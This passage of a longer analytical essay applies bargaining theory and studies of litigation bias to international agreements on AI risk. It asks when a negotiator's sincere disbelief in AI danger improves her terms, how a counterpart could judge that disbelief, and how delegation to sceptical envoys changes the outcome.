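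This result depends on the even split, because disbelief helps a party most when she bargains badly. A disbeliever strong enough to push the counterpart to its limit would pay 20 whatever she believed, so her mistake could only hurt her. If she were so weak that she always paid her own limit, seeing 4 points instead of 10 would cut her payment from 100 to 40.

The calculation also assumes that the counterpart knows what the disbeliever believes and responds to it coolly. The counterpart pays 90 because it would rather gain 10 than nothing. But it may think that two sides facing the same danger should pay the same, and refuse to reward the other for being wrong. Schelling allows for this in his house example, where the buyer's bet fails if the seller is angry enough to refuse the sale out of spite. A government might also refuse if it had to explain to voters why it was paying three times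 as much as its rival.

It also matters when the counterpart learns of the mistaken belief. Suppose the counterpart has publicly promised to pay no more than 60 and cannot go back on it. A bluffer who had only claimed to see 4 points could abandon the claim, pay 60 herself and gain 40. A sincere disbeliever thinks the agreement is worth only 40 to her, so she refuses, and both sides get nothing. Had the counterpart known of her disbelief before making the promise, it could have stayed free to pay 90.

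### When both sides disbelieve

The counterpart can also deceive itself. If both sides see only 4 points, they value the agreement at 80 in total, less than the 120 it costs. Neither will see a reason to sign or recognise that they have reached an impasse, although each would really have gained 40 from an even split.

| | Counterpart sees 10 points | Counterpart sees 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiator sees 10 points** | 40 / 40 | 10 / 70 |
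| **Negotiator sees 4 points** | 70 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

The first number in each cell is the negotiator's true gain and the second is the counterpart's. Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver does best by holding his course while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash. Here, a negotiator gains more by disbelieving the danger if the other side sees it clearly (70 instead of 40), and more by seeing it clearly if the other side disbelieves it (10 instead of 0).

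The game has two equilibria in which one side disbelieves and the other does not. The talks then always succeed, and the disbeliever gets 70 while the other side gets 10. In a third equilibrium, each side disbelieves at random with the same probability. If the counterpart disbelieves with probability *q*, an accurate negotiator can expect 40(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, and a disbeliever can expect 70(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = 0.75. The talks fail when both sides disbelieve, which happens in 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of cases. Each side expects a gain of 17.5, less than half of the 40 each would get if both saw the facts correctly.

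The equilibrium describes two situations more realistic than people choosing their beliefs at random. In one, each government picks an envoy without knowing whom the other will send, and some of the candidates doubt the danger. In the other, negotiators meet at random in a large population where three-quarters are disbelievers. In both, the trouble arises because the two sides can't coordinate on who will be the disbeliever.

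Schelling described this trouble in a simpler game, in which whoever commits first wins and both get nothing if both commit. He imagined a society in which everyone regards "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people bargain face to face, the first to make an offer with those words wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then neither can give way. Beliefs about AI risk are more like the letters, because ministers and their advisers form them at home over years. By the time the delegations meet, both may already hold beliefs that rule out a deal.

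The outcome depends on how deep the disbelief goes. If both sides see 6 points instead of 4, each values the agreement at 60, so together they are willing to pay exactly the 120. Each pays 60 and gains 40, as if both had been right. If only one side sees 6 points, it gains 60 and the other gains 20. In this example, mild disbelief therefore never hurts the side that holds it, but if both sides' disbelief is deeper, they reach no agreement.

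### Why persuasion spoils the bargain

The disbeliever's 70 depends on the counterpart continuing to see 10 points. At 10 points, the counterpart pays 90 and she pays 30. If she persuades it to see only 8, she pays 40. If it sees fewer than 8, there is no deal, so she would lose the deal by convincing it of her own view of 4 points.

So the persuasion route and the commitment route conflict. On the commitment route, a disbeliever gets good terms when her counterpart is sure that she is sincere and equally sure that she is wrong. The better she argues, the less the counterpart will concede. This is a difficulty for the theory that self-deception is useful because it persuades others. A government that wants another country to bear most of the burden of an AI agreement would be better served by a sincere but unconvincing envoy than by a persuasive one.

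Persuading the counterpart still suits a party that wants to be left alone. It can also lead to a light agreement instead of a strict one. Suppose the light agreement costs 30 and cuts the risk by 5 points. If both sides see only two-fifths of any reduction, each values this one at 20, and together that covers the cost. Each pays 15 for a reduction actually worth 50, a gain of 35. That is nearly as much as the 40 each would gain from the full agreement with an even split, but only half of what the disbeliever could have gained if the counterpart had stayed worried.

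All of these figures assume that the disbeliever is wrong. Suppose instead that the true reduction is 4 points, so the honest doubter is right and the worried counterpart is wrong. The full agreement is then worth 40 to each side, or 80 in total, and should not go ahead because it costs 120. If the parties sign it anyway on the terms above, the doubter pays 30 and gains 10, while the counterpart pays 90 and loses 50. If the doubter persuaded the counterpart, she would save it from a bad deal but lose her own small gain. The counterpart cannot tell from the terms on offer whether it is paying more because the doubter is wrong or because it is wrong itself.

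### Optimistic lawyers

Lawsuits are a closer parallel than house sales, because the parties disagree about a probability. A plaintiff and a defendant can save the cost of a trial by settling, but each may overrate its chance of winning. *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* (Bar-Gill, 2002) works out the level of optimism that serves a litigant best. The paper became a journal article, *The Evolution and Persistence of Optimism in Litigation* (Bar-Gill, 2006), which holds that optimistic lawyers get better settlements "by credibly threatening to resort to costly litigation".

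Bar-Gill assumes, as the AI example does, that the parties settle halfway between their reservation points. In one of his illustrations, the award is 500 and a trial costs the two sides 100 in total. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning and would bear half the costs. A realistic plaintiff expects 250 from a trial, less 50 in costs, and will settle for anything above 200. A realistic defendant will pay up to 300, so they settle at 250. If the plaintiff overrates his chances by 10 percentage points, he will not accept less than 250, and they settle at 275, which is 25 more than he would get with a realistic estimate.

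The parties can settle only if their combined optimism is no greater than the total cost of a trial divided by the award, which here is 20 points. If both overrate their chances by 10 points, the plaintiff's minimum and the defendant's maximum are both exactly 250, so they settle at the price two realists would have agreed on. The same thing happens in the AI example, where two sides that each see 6 points pay 60 each.

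Bar-Gill then asks which levels of optimism would survive if lawyers who earned less than average lost business or if younger lawyers copied successful ones. Pessimists disappear because they accept poor settlements, and extreme optimists disappear because they always end up in court. If everyone is equally optimistic, that level is stable only at half the limit, or 10 points in the illustration. A more optimistic newcomer would never settle, and a less optimistic one would settle on worse terms than everyone else.

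This balance leaves no margin for error. Bar-Gill tests it by letting the defendant misjudge the plaintiff's true chances at random, typically by about 5 points. The stable level of optimism falls to 7.1 points, because lawyers do better if they leave a little room for mistakes. Even so, only 86% of cases now settle. Two realists would settle every time, because their wider range easily covers errors of that size. When the errors are much larger, optimism rises again, since leaving enough room to guarantee a settlement costs too much.

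Lawsuits differ from AI agreements in two ways. The first is what the parties save by agreeing. Litigants save the cost of a trial, which stays the same however large the award. As the award grows, the same difference of opinion is worth more money, so a smaller one is enough to prevent a settlement. In the AI example, agreement reduces the danger to both sides, so it becomes more valuable as the potential loss grows. With a loss of 1,000 each, the deal can survive 8 points of combined disbelief out of a possible 20. With a loss of 2,000 each and the same cost, it can survive 14. This holds only if the doubter accepts how bad a catastrophe would be and disputes only how likely it is.

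The second is the force that keeps lawyers' optimism moderate. Lawyers handle many cases, and those who misjudge them lose money and clients. Governments rarely negotiate over advanced AI and don't go out of business for negotiating badly, and the main harm from a failed agreement might be a catastrophe that comes years later or never. Bar-Gill's argument for why cautious optimism might survive among lawyers gives no reason to expect that disbelief about AI will stop at a useful level.

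Clients can also choose an optimistic lawyer on purpose. Bar-Gill shows that if both clients do this and can see each other's choices, any pair of lawyers whose combined optimism adds up to exactly the limit is an equilibrium, even if one lawyer is a realist and the other has all the optimism. In AI negotiations, a government could use strategic delegation in the same way. In the example, the best envoy to send against an accurate counterpart is one who sees 2 points, but the government would have to know the true figure to pick her. Bar-Gill notes that a lawyer could get the same effect by misleading her client about the chances of winning, which legal ethics forbids. A minister's advisers could similarly mislead him about AI risk, and he would then bargain harder than they would.

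People can also doubt their own judgement. Deffains and Langlais (2009), in *Legal Interpretative Process and Litigants' Cognitive Biases*, study a plaintiff who overrates his case but also dislikes risk, and so gives his chance of winning less weight than he otherwise would. He knows how strong his case is, while the defendant does not and makes him a single final offer. They find that dislike of risk can make trials more or less common than in the standard model without bias, and that it matters who makes the offer. They suggest that people's confidence in their beliefs is probably more important than the beliefs themselves. A minister who thinks that AI is probably safe but worries about being wrong may concede a lot for protection. A minister without that worry gets better terms, but she is also less likely to have prepared for a mistake.

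### Mistakes about what the other side will do

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, the economists Heller and Winter (2020) ask more generally when mistaken beliefs can last because they help the people who hold them. In their theory, each of two players has a rule that determines what he believes the other is doing, based on what the other actually does. Each player then takes the action that seems best to him given that belief. The rules form an equilibrium if neither player could do better with a different rule, given how both would then behave.

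For example, suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both see the market correctly, each produces one-third and earns a profit of one-ninth. Now suppose the first firm is convinced, whatever happens, that the second will produce nothing. It produces one-half, as a monopolist would. The second firm sees this and cuts its own output to one-quarter, because producing more would push the price too low. The first firm's belief is wrong, but it now earns one-eighth, while its rival earns only one-sixteenth.

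Heller and Winter call the first firm "strategically stubborn", and they prove that every game in their framework has an equilibrium of this kind. The stubborn player has a fixed belief and takes the action he would commit to in advance if he could. The flexible player sees the situation accurately and responds as well as he can. In the matching outcome of the AI agreement, the disbeliever sees 2 points and gains 80, while the accurate counterpart signs for almost nothing.

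Whether a mistaken belief gives one side an advantage over the other depends on whether the other side reacts by backing down or by doing the same. When two firms compete on output, wishful thinking about the rival lowers both firms' profits if both do it, but the firm that does it more earns more than the other. The game of Chicken works the same way. When firms compete on price, a firm that wrongly expects its rival to charge a high price charges a high price itself, the rival follows, and both earn more. The firm with the stronger illusion, however, earns less than the other.

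Heller and Winter prove that biased beliefs lead to the same outcomes as accurate ones when one player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best for him whatever the other does. He will take that action whatever he thinks the other is doing, and the other cannot gain by misjudging him. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players still refuse to cooperate.

This last result does not carry over to beliefs about AI risk. The biases that Heller and Winter study concern the other player's behaviour, while a disbeliever is mistaken about how dangerous the world is, and so about her own interests. If a precaution costs one government 20 and is worth 50 to it and 50 to its rival, taking it is that government's best choice whatever the rival does, so no mistake about the rival could stop it. But if the government thinks the precaution is worth only 10, it will refuse to pay 20. The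 rival then has a reason to pay, to get its own benefit of 50. By the split formula, the rival covers the whole cost and adds 10 as an inducement. The disbelieving government actually gains 60, but would have gained only 30 if it had understood the danger and paid for the precaution itself. Its rival gains 20 instead of 50.

A mistake about the danger can therefore be a stronger bargaining tool than a mistake about the other side, but it can also do more harm. Each player in Heller and Winter's theory responds sensibly to something the other might have done, so neither does anything that would be foolish whatever the other did. A government that misjudges the danger can turn down a precaution that it should take whatever its rivals do, and it then goes without that precaution if no rival offers to pay.

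The conditions that make a mistaken belief useful do carry over. The player has to act on the belief even when it would be better not to, and the other side has to notice the belief and adjust to it. Heller and Winter describe several habits that could fix a belief in place and make it visible, such as relying on experts with a known slant or passionately following an ideology. All of their results hold if the other player nearly always notices the bias, but only some hold if he seldom does. How a counterpart in AI talks could tell what an envoy believes is a separate problem.

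Their theory also describes strategic delegation. In one version, two clear-headed players each choose an agent with a particular bias to play for them, and the agents can see each other's biases. The result is equivalent to the broadest form of their equilibrium. A government would fit this version exactly if it sent an envoy who was sure the other side would give in. Sending an envoy who doubted the danger would be the same method with a different kind of mistake.

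### Boldness that nobody sees

A mistaken belief can help its holder even if the other side never notices it. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011), two individuals want the same prize, such as food or territory. Each claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the prize. They judge each other's strength with some error, and an overconfident individual also overrates its own strength.

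If nobody made errors, there would be no fights, because the weaker one would always stand aside. With errors, overconfidence has two advantages. An overconfident individual sometimes claims a prize that a stronger but more cautious rival has left alone, and it does not walk away from prizes that it would have won. Its disadvantage is that it gets into more fights that it loses. In the simpler version of the model, the balance depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of a fight:

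| Prize divided by cost of a fight | What evolution favours |
|---|---|
| More than 1.5 | Overconfidence in everyone |
| Between one-third and 1.5 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals, or accurate ones if errors are small |
| Less than one-third | Underconfidence in everyone, or a mixture of accurate and very underconfident individuals if errors are moderate |

In a more realistic version of the model, where errors vary continuously, overconfidence prevails when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the harm from a fight. The same threshold holds with three competitors. The threshold is lower when the loser suffers much more than the winner, at about 0.45 if the winner suffers a fifth as much.

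Biologists call the game of Chicken "Hawk-Dove". Hawks always fight for a prize and Doves always back down. Johnson and Fowler treat Hawks as infinitely overconfident and Doves as infinitely underconfident, and find that moderately overconfident individuals beat both. Bar-Gill found much the same among lawyers, but for a different reason. Optimistic lawyers do better because their opponents concede. In Johnson and Fowler's model, individuals do not know how confident their rivals are, so the model does not support the commitment route. Instead, it suggests that overconfident individuals may do better because they try for things that others leave alone.

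A negotiator can be wrong about its own strength as well as about AI risk, and one that rates the risk low may still judge its strength correctly. Either mistake can have the same effect on the terms, because the value of an agreement to a government depends on how it expects to fare without one. A government that overrates its chance of winning a race to build advanced AI will undervalue an agreement to slow down, even if it judges the danger correctly. Its reservation point, the most it will concede for a deal, falls as it would if the government underrated the danger, and its counterpart will see the same reluctance to concede.

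The model probably overstates the rewards of boldness in AI talks. In the model, every fight ends with someone winning the prize. But if two governments hold out for better terms on a safety agreement and the talks fail, neither gets them, and both remain exposed to whatever danger there is. If that danger is large compared with the money they are arguing over, the prize is small relative to the harm from failed talks, and caution would do better in the model.

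Johnson and Fowler do not expect people to adjust so neatly. In their model, greater uncertainty about rivals strengthens the favoured bias, whether that is overconfidence or underconfidence. They predict that, where the prize is large enough, overconfidence will be especially common in international relations and in dealings with new or complex technologies, because people understand these poorly. They also suggest that people may have inherited the bias from a past in which the losses from conflict were smaller relative to the possible gains, and that it may now do harm in settings such as war.

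## How could the other side know that the disbelief is sincere?

Overconfidence can benefit an animal even if its rivals never notice it, but a negotiator who relies on the commitment route needs her counterpart to recognize her disbelief. The counterpart will give way only if it expects her to refuse a worse offer. Announcing that she thinks AI is safe should leave it about as unsure as before, because a bluffer who wanted a better deal would say the same thing.

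Schelling notes that a man can prove his health by calling on a reputable doctor, or his income by opening audited books, but no auditor can certify what a minister believes about AI. Studying her face would help little, since people are not very good at spotting lies. The other side therefore has to decide what to offer while still uncertain whether her disbelief is sincere.

### How sure the counterpart has to be

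In the invented example, the agreement costs 120 and truly benefits each side by 100. Suppose a negotiator says that it cuts the risk by only 4 points, which would make it worth 40 to her. The counterpart does not know whether she believes this. Suppose also that the two sides no longer split the surplus evenly. Instead, the counterpart makes one final offer, which she can accept or reject.

If the counterpart asks her to pay 40, she will accept whether she is sincere or bluffing, and the counterpart will pay 80 and gain 20. If it asks for 100, a bluffer will still accept, because she knows the agreement is worth 100 to her, and the counterpart will gain 80. A sincere disbeliever will refuse anything above 40, which leaves both sides with nothing. The counterpart therefore has no reason to ask for an amount between 40 and 100.

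Let *p* be the chance that she is sincere. Asking for 40 gets the counterpart 20 for sure, while asking for 100 gets it 80 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so the counterpart should ask for 40 only if it thinks the chance of sincerity is at least 75%.

The threshold depends on how little danger she claims to see:

| Cut in risk she claims to see | Most a sincere disbeliever would pay | Counterpart's gain if it asks for that | Chance of sincerity needed |
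|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| 6 points | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 4 points | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| 3 points | 30 | 10 | 87.5% |
| 2 points | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A negotiator's mild doubts only have to be plausible, but if she claims to see almost no danger, the counterpart must be almost certain she is sincere. When the counterpart knew her beliefs and split the surplus evenly, she did best by seeing only 2 points of danger. If she took that position here, the counterpart would have to be certain of her sincerity, and even then it would gain nothing by conceding.

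Bluffers also make things worse for people who mean what they say. Suppose the counterpart thinks sincerity and bluffing are equally likely. It will ask for 100 and expect to gain 40 on average. Bluffers will pay the 100, but talks with sincere disbelievers will fail, even though a payment of 40 would have left the disbeliever's side 60 better off and the counterpart 20 better off.

The counterpart can improve its guess by looking for things that sincere disbelievers do more often than bluffers. To raise its estimate that the disbelief is sincere from 50% to 75%, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, it needs a sign that is three times as common among sincere disbelievers as among bluffers. If it starts at 25%, reaching 75% takes a sign that is nine times as common. A speech that both kinds of negotiator are equally likely to give doesn't change the odds.

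Walking out can also be a sign of sincerity, but only if the negotiator does not expect a better offer to follow. Suppose the counterpart asks 80 for something a bluffer values at 100. She gains 20 if she accepts, and 60 if she refuses and the counterpart comes back asking for 40, so she will refuse if she thinks the chance of that second offer is more than one in three. A counterpart that usually comes back with a lower price therefore learns little from her refusal.

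### A belief that nobody can see

A bias that nobody else can see cannot change how others treat the person who has it, so it can only lead her to choose badly. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modeled a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a game. Each person acts on her own preferences, which may differ from what actually benefits her, and the preferences of people who do well become more common. If players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable population has to end up in a Nash equilibrium in terms of actual benefits, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only her own action.

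The same holds for hidden disbelief in the AI example. A counterpart that cannot see beliefs has to ask everyone for the same price. If it asks for 40, the bluffer and the sincere disbeliever both pay 40. If it asks for 70, the bluffer accepts and gains 30, while the disbeliever refuses and gains nothing. Sincere disbelief can still lower the price if it is common, because a counterpart that expects most envoys to be sincere will ask everyone for 40. But bluffers also get the low price, so no individual does better by being sincere.

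Diplomats usually know something about each other's views, so the cases between full and zero visibility matter more. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that some outcomes that are stable with hidden preferences can break down if players have even a small chance of seeing a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by changing only her own action, do not break down this way if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players see it.

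Speeches about AI resemble the signal that Pardo studied, because officials give many of them and each reveals almost nothing. A leaked memo is more like a fully revealing signal. Leaks may occur in very few negotiations, but one can settle whether the disbelief is sincere. The comparison is loose, since both results concern preferences that spread through a population over time, and a government may negotiate about AI only a few times.

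Heller and Winter work through partial visibility for the two firms that compete on output. The stubborn firm earned one-eighth instead of one-ninth when its rival could see that it held a mistaken belief. Now suppose that if the firm adopted a different belief, its rival would notice only with some probability, and would otherwise go on producing the same amount. Their formulas for output give these results:

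| Chance that the rival notices | What the stubborn firm thinks the rival produces | What the rival produces | Stubborn firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

If the rival has an even chance of noticing the stubborn firm's false belief, the firm keeps almost two-thirds of the extra profit. But its most profitable belief is then much closer to the truth, and if the rival never notices, the most profitable belief is the correct one. The threshold in the AI example also favors milder disbelief, since a counterpart needs less proof before it concedes to a negotiator with mild doubts. Heller and Winter derived the result about firms for one kind of market and left the general case to future research.

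### Signs of a real belief

Several kinds of evidence could help the other side judge whether an envoy or minister means what she says, but a determined bluffer could fake each of them to some degree.

Heller and Winter count a person's choice of experts and newspapers among the signs of a biased belief. If a minister has taken advice for years only from researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, she probably agrees with them. A bluffer could easily appoint sceptics to an official panel and get her real advice in private, but she would find it harder to hide the private advisers, because their contracts and meetings leave traces.

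**Ideology and character.** Someone who has spent a career arguing that governments exaggerate the dangers of new technology probably thinks the same about AI, and a bluffer would have had to start faking this view years before the talks. But politicians do adopt their party's views to get promoted, and a minister who dislikes regulation may oppose an AI treaty even if she thinks the danger is real. A counterpart who took her for a sceptic would misjudge her beliefs but still correctly expect her to refuse. Heller and Winter also mention traits such as narcissism and naivety, which may be hard to fake for months but reveal little about a person's views on AI.

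A government that sees little danger has no reason to pay for safety research or to make companies test their models, so neglecting these precautions at home can be a sign of sincere disbelief. But a bluffing government may neglect them too. In the earlier example, a precaution costs a government 20 and is truly worth 50 to it, so a bluffer that goes without it to look sincere loses 30. If the other side then asks the bluffer for 40 instead of 100, it saves 60 and still comes out ahead. Bluffing would stop being worthwhile only if the bluffer lost more than 60 by going without precautions. Neglect is therefore good evidence of sincerity only when it would be very harmful if the danger were real.

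A bluffer could report low spending on safety research and avoid most of the harm by hiding the work in a military budget. Low spending can also have causes other than disbelief. A poor country may be unable to afford the research, and a worried one may hope to benefit from research that others pay for.

Internal assessments, which officials write to guide their own decisions, come closest to Schelling's audited books. A government could still write one in order to leak it, or publish the most reassuring of several and keep its worries off paper. Even a genuine report may give only the view of an agency that the minister ignores. A disbeliever who wants better terms also faces another difficulty. A report detailed enough to prove her sincerity contains her best arguments, and if they persuade the counterpart, she could lose the deal.

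Officials' actions before anyone proposed talks are useful evidence of what they believe, because they had less reason to pretend then. A ministry that let AI systems run essential services without a backup probably thought them safe, though it may only have been short of money. A bluffer would have to take such risks for years to create a false record. This evidence can be out of date, because people change their minds. It may also be hard to find a time when nobody was bargaining, since governments and companies that expect AI talks have a reason to prepare for them early.

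Signs of sincerity are stronger evidence when different people control them. If two independent signs are each three times as common among sincere disbelievers as among pretenders, together they multiply the odds of sincerity by nine. If one press office arranged the expert panel, the speeches and the leak, the three together may be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

Even in hindsight, it may be hard to tell whether a belief was sincere. Before the second Gulf War, the Bush administration was confident that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Heller and Winter suggest that strategic motives may have distorted that confidence, but they add that other interpretations are possible and that researchers rarely have the private information they would need. A counterpart in AI talks would usually know less than a historian.

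### Sending someone who really doubts

A government or company that understands the danger can appoint a sincere sceptic instead of deceiving itself. If she has published her doubts for years, the counterpart can check her record before the talks begin, and she doesn't have to pretend. In the example, a counterpart that is sure she is sincere and that her decision is final will ask for 40. Her government knows the agreement is worth 100, so it gains 60. If the counterpart had known it was facing an accurate negotiator, it would have asked for 100, leaving her government with no gain.

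Schelling describes two ways an agent can strengthen the position of its principal, the person or body it represents. First, the principal can give the agent instructions that are visibly hard to change. A board might authorise its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house when the directors cannot meet again for several months. Second, the agent can have interests of its own. An insurance company settling a car accident can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future accidents. A sceptical envoy likewise has her own reasons to refuse, so nobody needs to instruct her.

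A government can also bind itself by shaping what its public believes. Schelling gives the example of union officials who plan to ask for $2 and expect the company to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they try to persuade their members that the company could pay $2, and even that negotiators who get much less are incompetent. The company then faces a strike that the officials could not prevent even if they wanted to. Similarly, a government that had assured voters for years that AI was safe might be unable to sign an expensive agreement, even after its experts had become alarmed.

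In Heller and Winter's model of delegation, the principals make no further moves once their agents start to play, so they cannot recall or overrule an envoy.

Other economists have applied the idea to elections, where voters are the principals and the politician they elect is the agent who negotiates an environmental treaty. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that a voter has reason to support candidates who are less green than she is, because a politician who cares less about pollution will concede less to reduce it. But voters in every country can do the same. In the extreme case of global pollution, the politicians they elect pay no attention to the environment, and the treaty achieves nothing.

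Buchholz and his co-authors also compare this with a world in which governments cannot negotiate and voters know it. Politicians there can be greener, the damage can be lower, and the median voter (the one in the middle of the range of opinion) can be better off. In the AI example, failed talks between two disbelieving sides left them where they would have been without talks. In this model, both sides can end up worse off than without talks, because the prospect of bargaining changes whom people elect. Similarly, if a country filled its government with AI sceptics to drive a harder bargain, they might also neglect precautions at home.

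In some later models, voters sometimes prefer the greener candidate. *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2020) reviews several. In a 2007 model by Roelfsema, strict rules at home can drive production abroad, and voters who care enough about the environment may choose a politician who cares even more. That result disappears if the pollution spreads perfectly across borders, as greenhouse gases do. The harm from an AI catastrophe might spread in much the same way. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* models two unlike countries that cannot compensate each other. One country elects a government greener than its median voter and the other elects a less green one, but the treaty still reduces pollution more than no cooperation would.

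Spycher and Winkler find a reason to send an alarmed agent when a treaty's members take into account only part of the harm their pollution does to one another. If a member country chooses an agent who rates the harm highly, the other members must count more harm to that country and cut their own pollution further. In one version of the model, agents also decide whether their countries join. If the treaty requires little enough, every country joins, and the principals choose agents so worried that the treaty produces the best overall result from the principals' point of view. An AI agreement could reward an alarmed envoy in this way if it made each country allow for the losses the others expected. The agreement in the invented example rewards doubt instead, because it only divides a cost.

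Spycher and Winkler assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Without that assumption, a counterpart would have to distinguish a sceptical envoy from one whose government had told her to sound sceptical.

Experiments on delegation have produced mixed results. In *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) randomly divided twelve people into four teams, and each team elected a delegate. The delegates decided how much to pay into a common fund and risked losses if the total fell short of a threshold. When teammates could suggest an amount, delegates contributed significantly less, because they gave more weight to the lower of their two teammates' suggestions. So a delegate may bargain harder than her own views would suggest because she is listening to the most reluctant people she represents.

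In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon found that groups elected generous leaders, replaced those who did not arrange full contributions, and ended up providing the public good in full. In some cases, though, a bare majority exploited everyone else. The leaders had no rival group to bargain with, so voters had nothing to gain from choosing a tough one. Neither experiment tested whether people would pick an envoy because she underrated a danger.

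### Going over the envoy's head

Appointing a sceptic brings no advantage if the counterpart can bargain with the person who appointed her. Schelling says a buyer who binds himself by a bet with a third party is moving the negotiation to that party, hoping they will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. If everyone with an interest can join the talks, the bargaining range is the same as before. A counterpart could likewise reject the envoy's limit of 40 and ask her head of government for 100.

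The counterpart's decision then depends on how likely the head of government is to overrule the envoy. In the example, holding out for 100 brings the counterpart 80 if she overrules the envoy and nothing if she does not, while asking for 40 brings it a certain 20. It should hold out if it thinks the chance that she will overrule the envoy is more than 25%. The counterpart may know that the envoy is sincere, but that no longer determines the price.

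The counterpart now has to work out what the head of government believes, and it can infer little from her choice of envoy. A leader who doubts the danger would naturally send an envoy who agrees with her, but a leader who sees the danger might send the same envoy to get better terms. Spycher and Winkler describe a chain of delegation that runs from voters to legislators, the head of government, department heads and finally civil servants. To get round a sceptic, the counterpart has to find someone further up the chain who sees the danger and can overrule her.

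Several things can keep the other side from getting a leader to change her envoys' position. One is lack of time. Schelling gives the example of American negotiators whose position Congress has fixed by law. If Congress will clearly not meet again before the talks end, nobody can change the position in time. The leader may also be impossible to reach. Schelling points out that a person known to be unavailable for messages can have an advantage, because nobody can talk him out of his position. A leader can also build a reputation for never reopening what her envoys have decided, so that each new counterpart expects an appeal to fail.

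A leader who has publicly praised her envoy's judgement would be embarrassed to overrule the envoy. Schelling notes that a party may try to keep the other side's public out of the talks, since staking a reputation on a pledge works only if people can see whether the negotiator kept it. A counterpart might therefore do better approaching the leader in private, where she could give way without looking weak.

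Bypassing a sceptic is hardest when voters have put the sceptic in charge. A leader can replace an envoy quickly, but voters usually have to wait for the next election, and a foreign government can't negotiate with millions of them. It can still try to convince them of the danger, though that might take years. If it succeeded, they would want an agreement for their own sake.

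## What does the disbeliever risk losing?

Even if her counterpart finds that nobody will overrule a sceptical negotiator, he may refuse her terms, and the talks then fail. Experimenters have studied this danger more closely than any other she faces. Her counterpart may also doubt the risk from AI as much as she does. Finally, her government may act on her belief elsewhere, for instance when it decides how much to spend on making its own AI systems safe.

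### A motorcycle, a car and a judge

Much of the evidence on failed bargains comes from lawsuits. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1995) cites a study of asbestos suits in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues, 1993) puts the share of civil disputes that settle at about 95%, and attributes the remaining trials to self-serving bias, meaning that each side sincerely expects the judge to favour it.

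A series of experiments used one case, adapted from a real lawsuit in Texas. A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students play the parties. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, and each knows that the other has read them. A judge has also read the file and chosen an award of $30,560, which the students do not learn until the end. Before they bargain, each student privately guesses the award and says what settlement would be fair. In the 1995 version, a guess within $5,000 of the true award earned a $1 bonus, so the students had a reason to report what they really expected.

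They then have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both submit sealed offers. If the offers overlap, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each loses $5,000 in legal fees. After six failed rounds, the judge's award takes effect and each side has paid $25,000. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the defendant started with $10 in cash, and each $10,000 in the case was worth $1. If the two sides settled at once for the judge's figure, the plaintiff would take home $3.06 and the defendant would keep $6.94. If they held out to the end, the award would be the same, but fees would leave the plaintiff with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44.

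*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted an award almost twice as large as defendants did. In the paper's own experiment, 98 business students bargained over the case for points towards their course grades. Of the 26 pairs who bargained in the ordinary way, 35% failed to settle, and legal fees averaged $27,308 a pair, nearly as much as the award. The other 23 pairs first did an exercise meant to reduce their bias. Across all 49 pairs, the two sides' guesses were $6,562 apart on average when they settled and $41,800 apart when they did not.

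A gap of that size is damaging because, as in Bar-Gill's model, two sides can settle only while they disagree by less than their combined legal costs. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reviews earlier models with the same condition. At the start of the accident case, failing to settle would cost a pair $50,000 in fees, so a pair $41,800 apart had a bargaining range about $8,000 wide. After one failed round, only $40,000 of the fees could still be saved, and the range had disappeared. The average pair that failed to settle therefore had about five minutes in which a deal was possible, if they cared only about money and kept to their first guesses. A pair $6,562 apart had a range for the first five rounds. An agreement to pause AI development would also lose value during slow talks if developers trained the dangerous models in the meantime.

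These figures don't prove that bias caused the failures, since a quarrelsome person might both overrate his case and refuse to settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* tested this by varying when the students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it, guessed the award and judged what would be fair. Landeo reports that pairs who knew their roles from the start showed more bias, failed to settle more often and took longer when they did settle. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers allowed for the differences in perception. Learning the role late probably reduced bias because people can read evidence in a biased way more easily than they can change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Officials in AI talks are usually like the students who knew their roles from the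 start, because they know whom they work for before they open the file.

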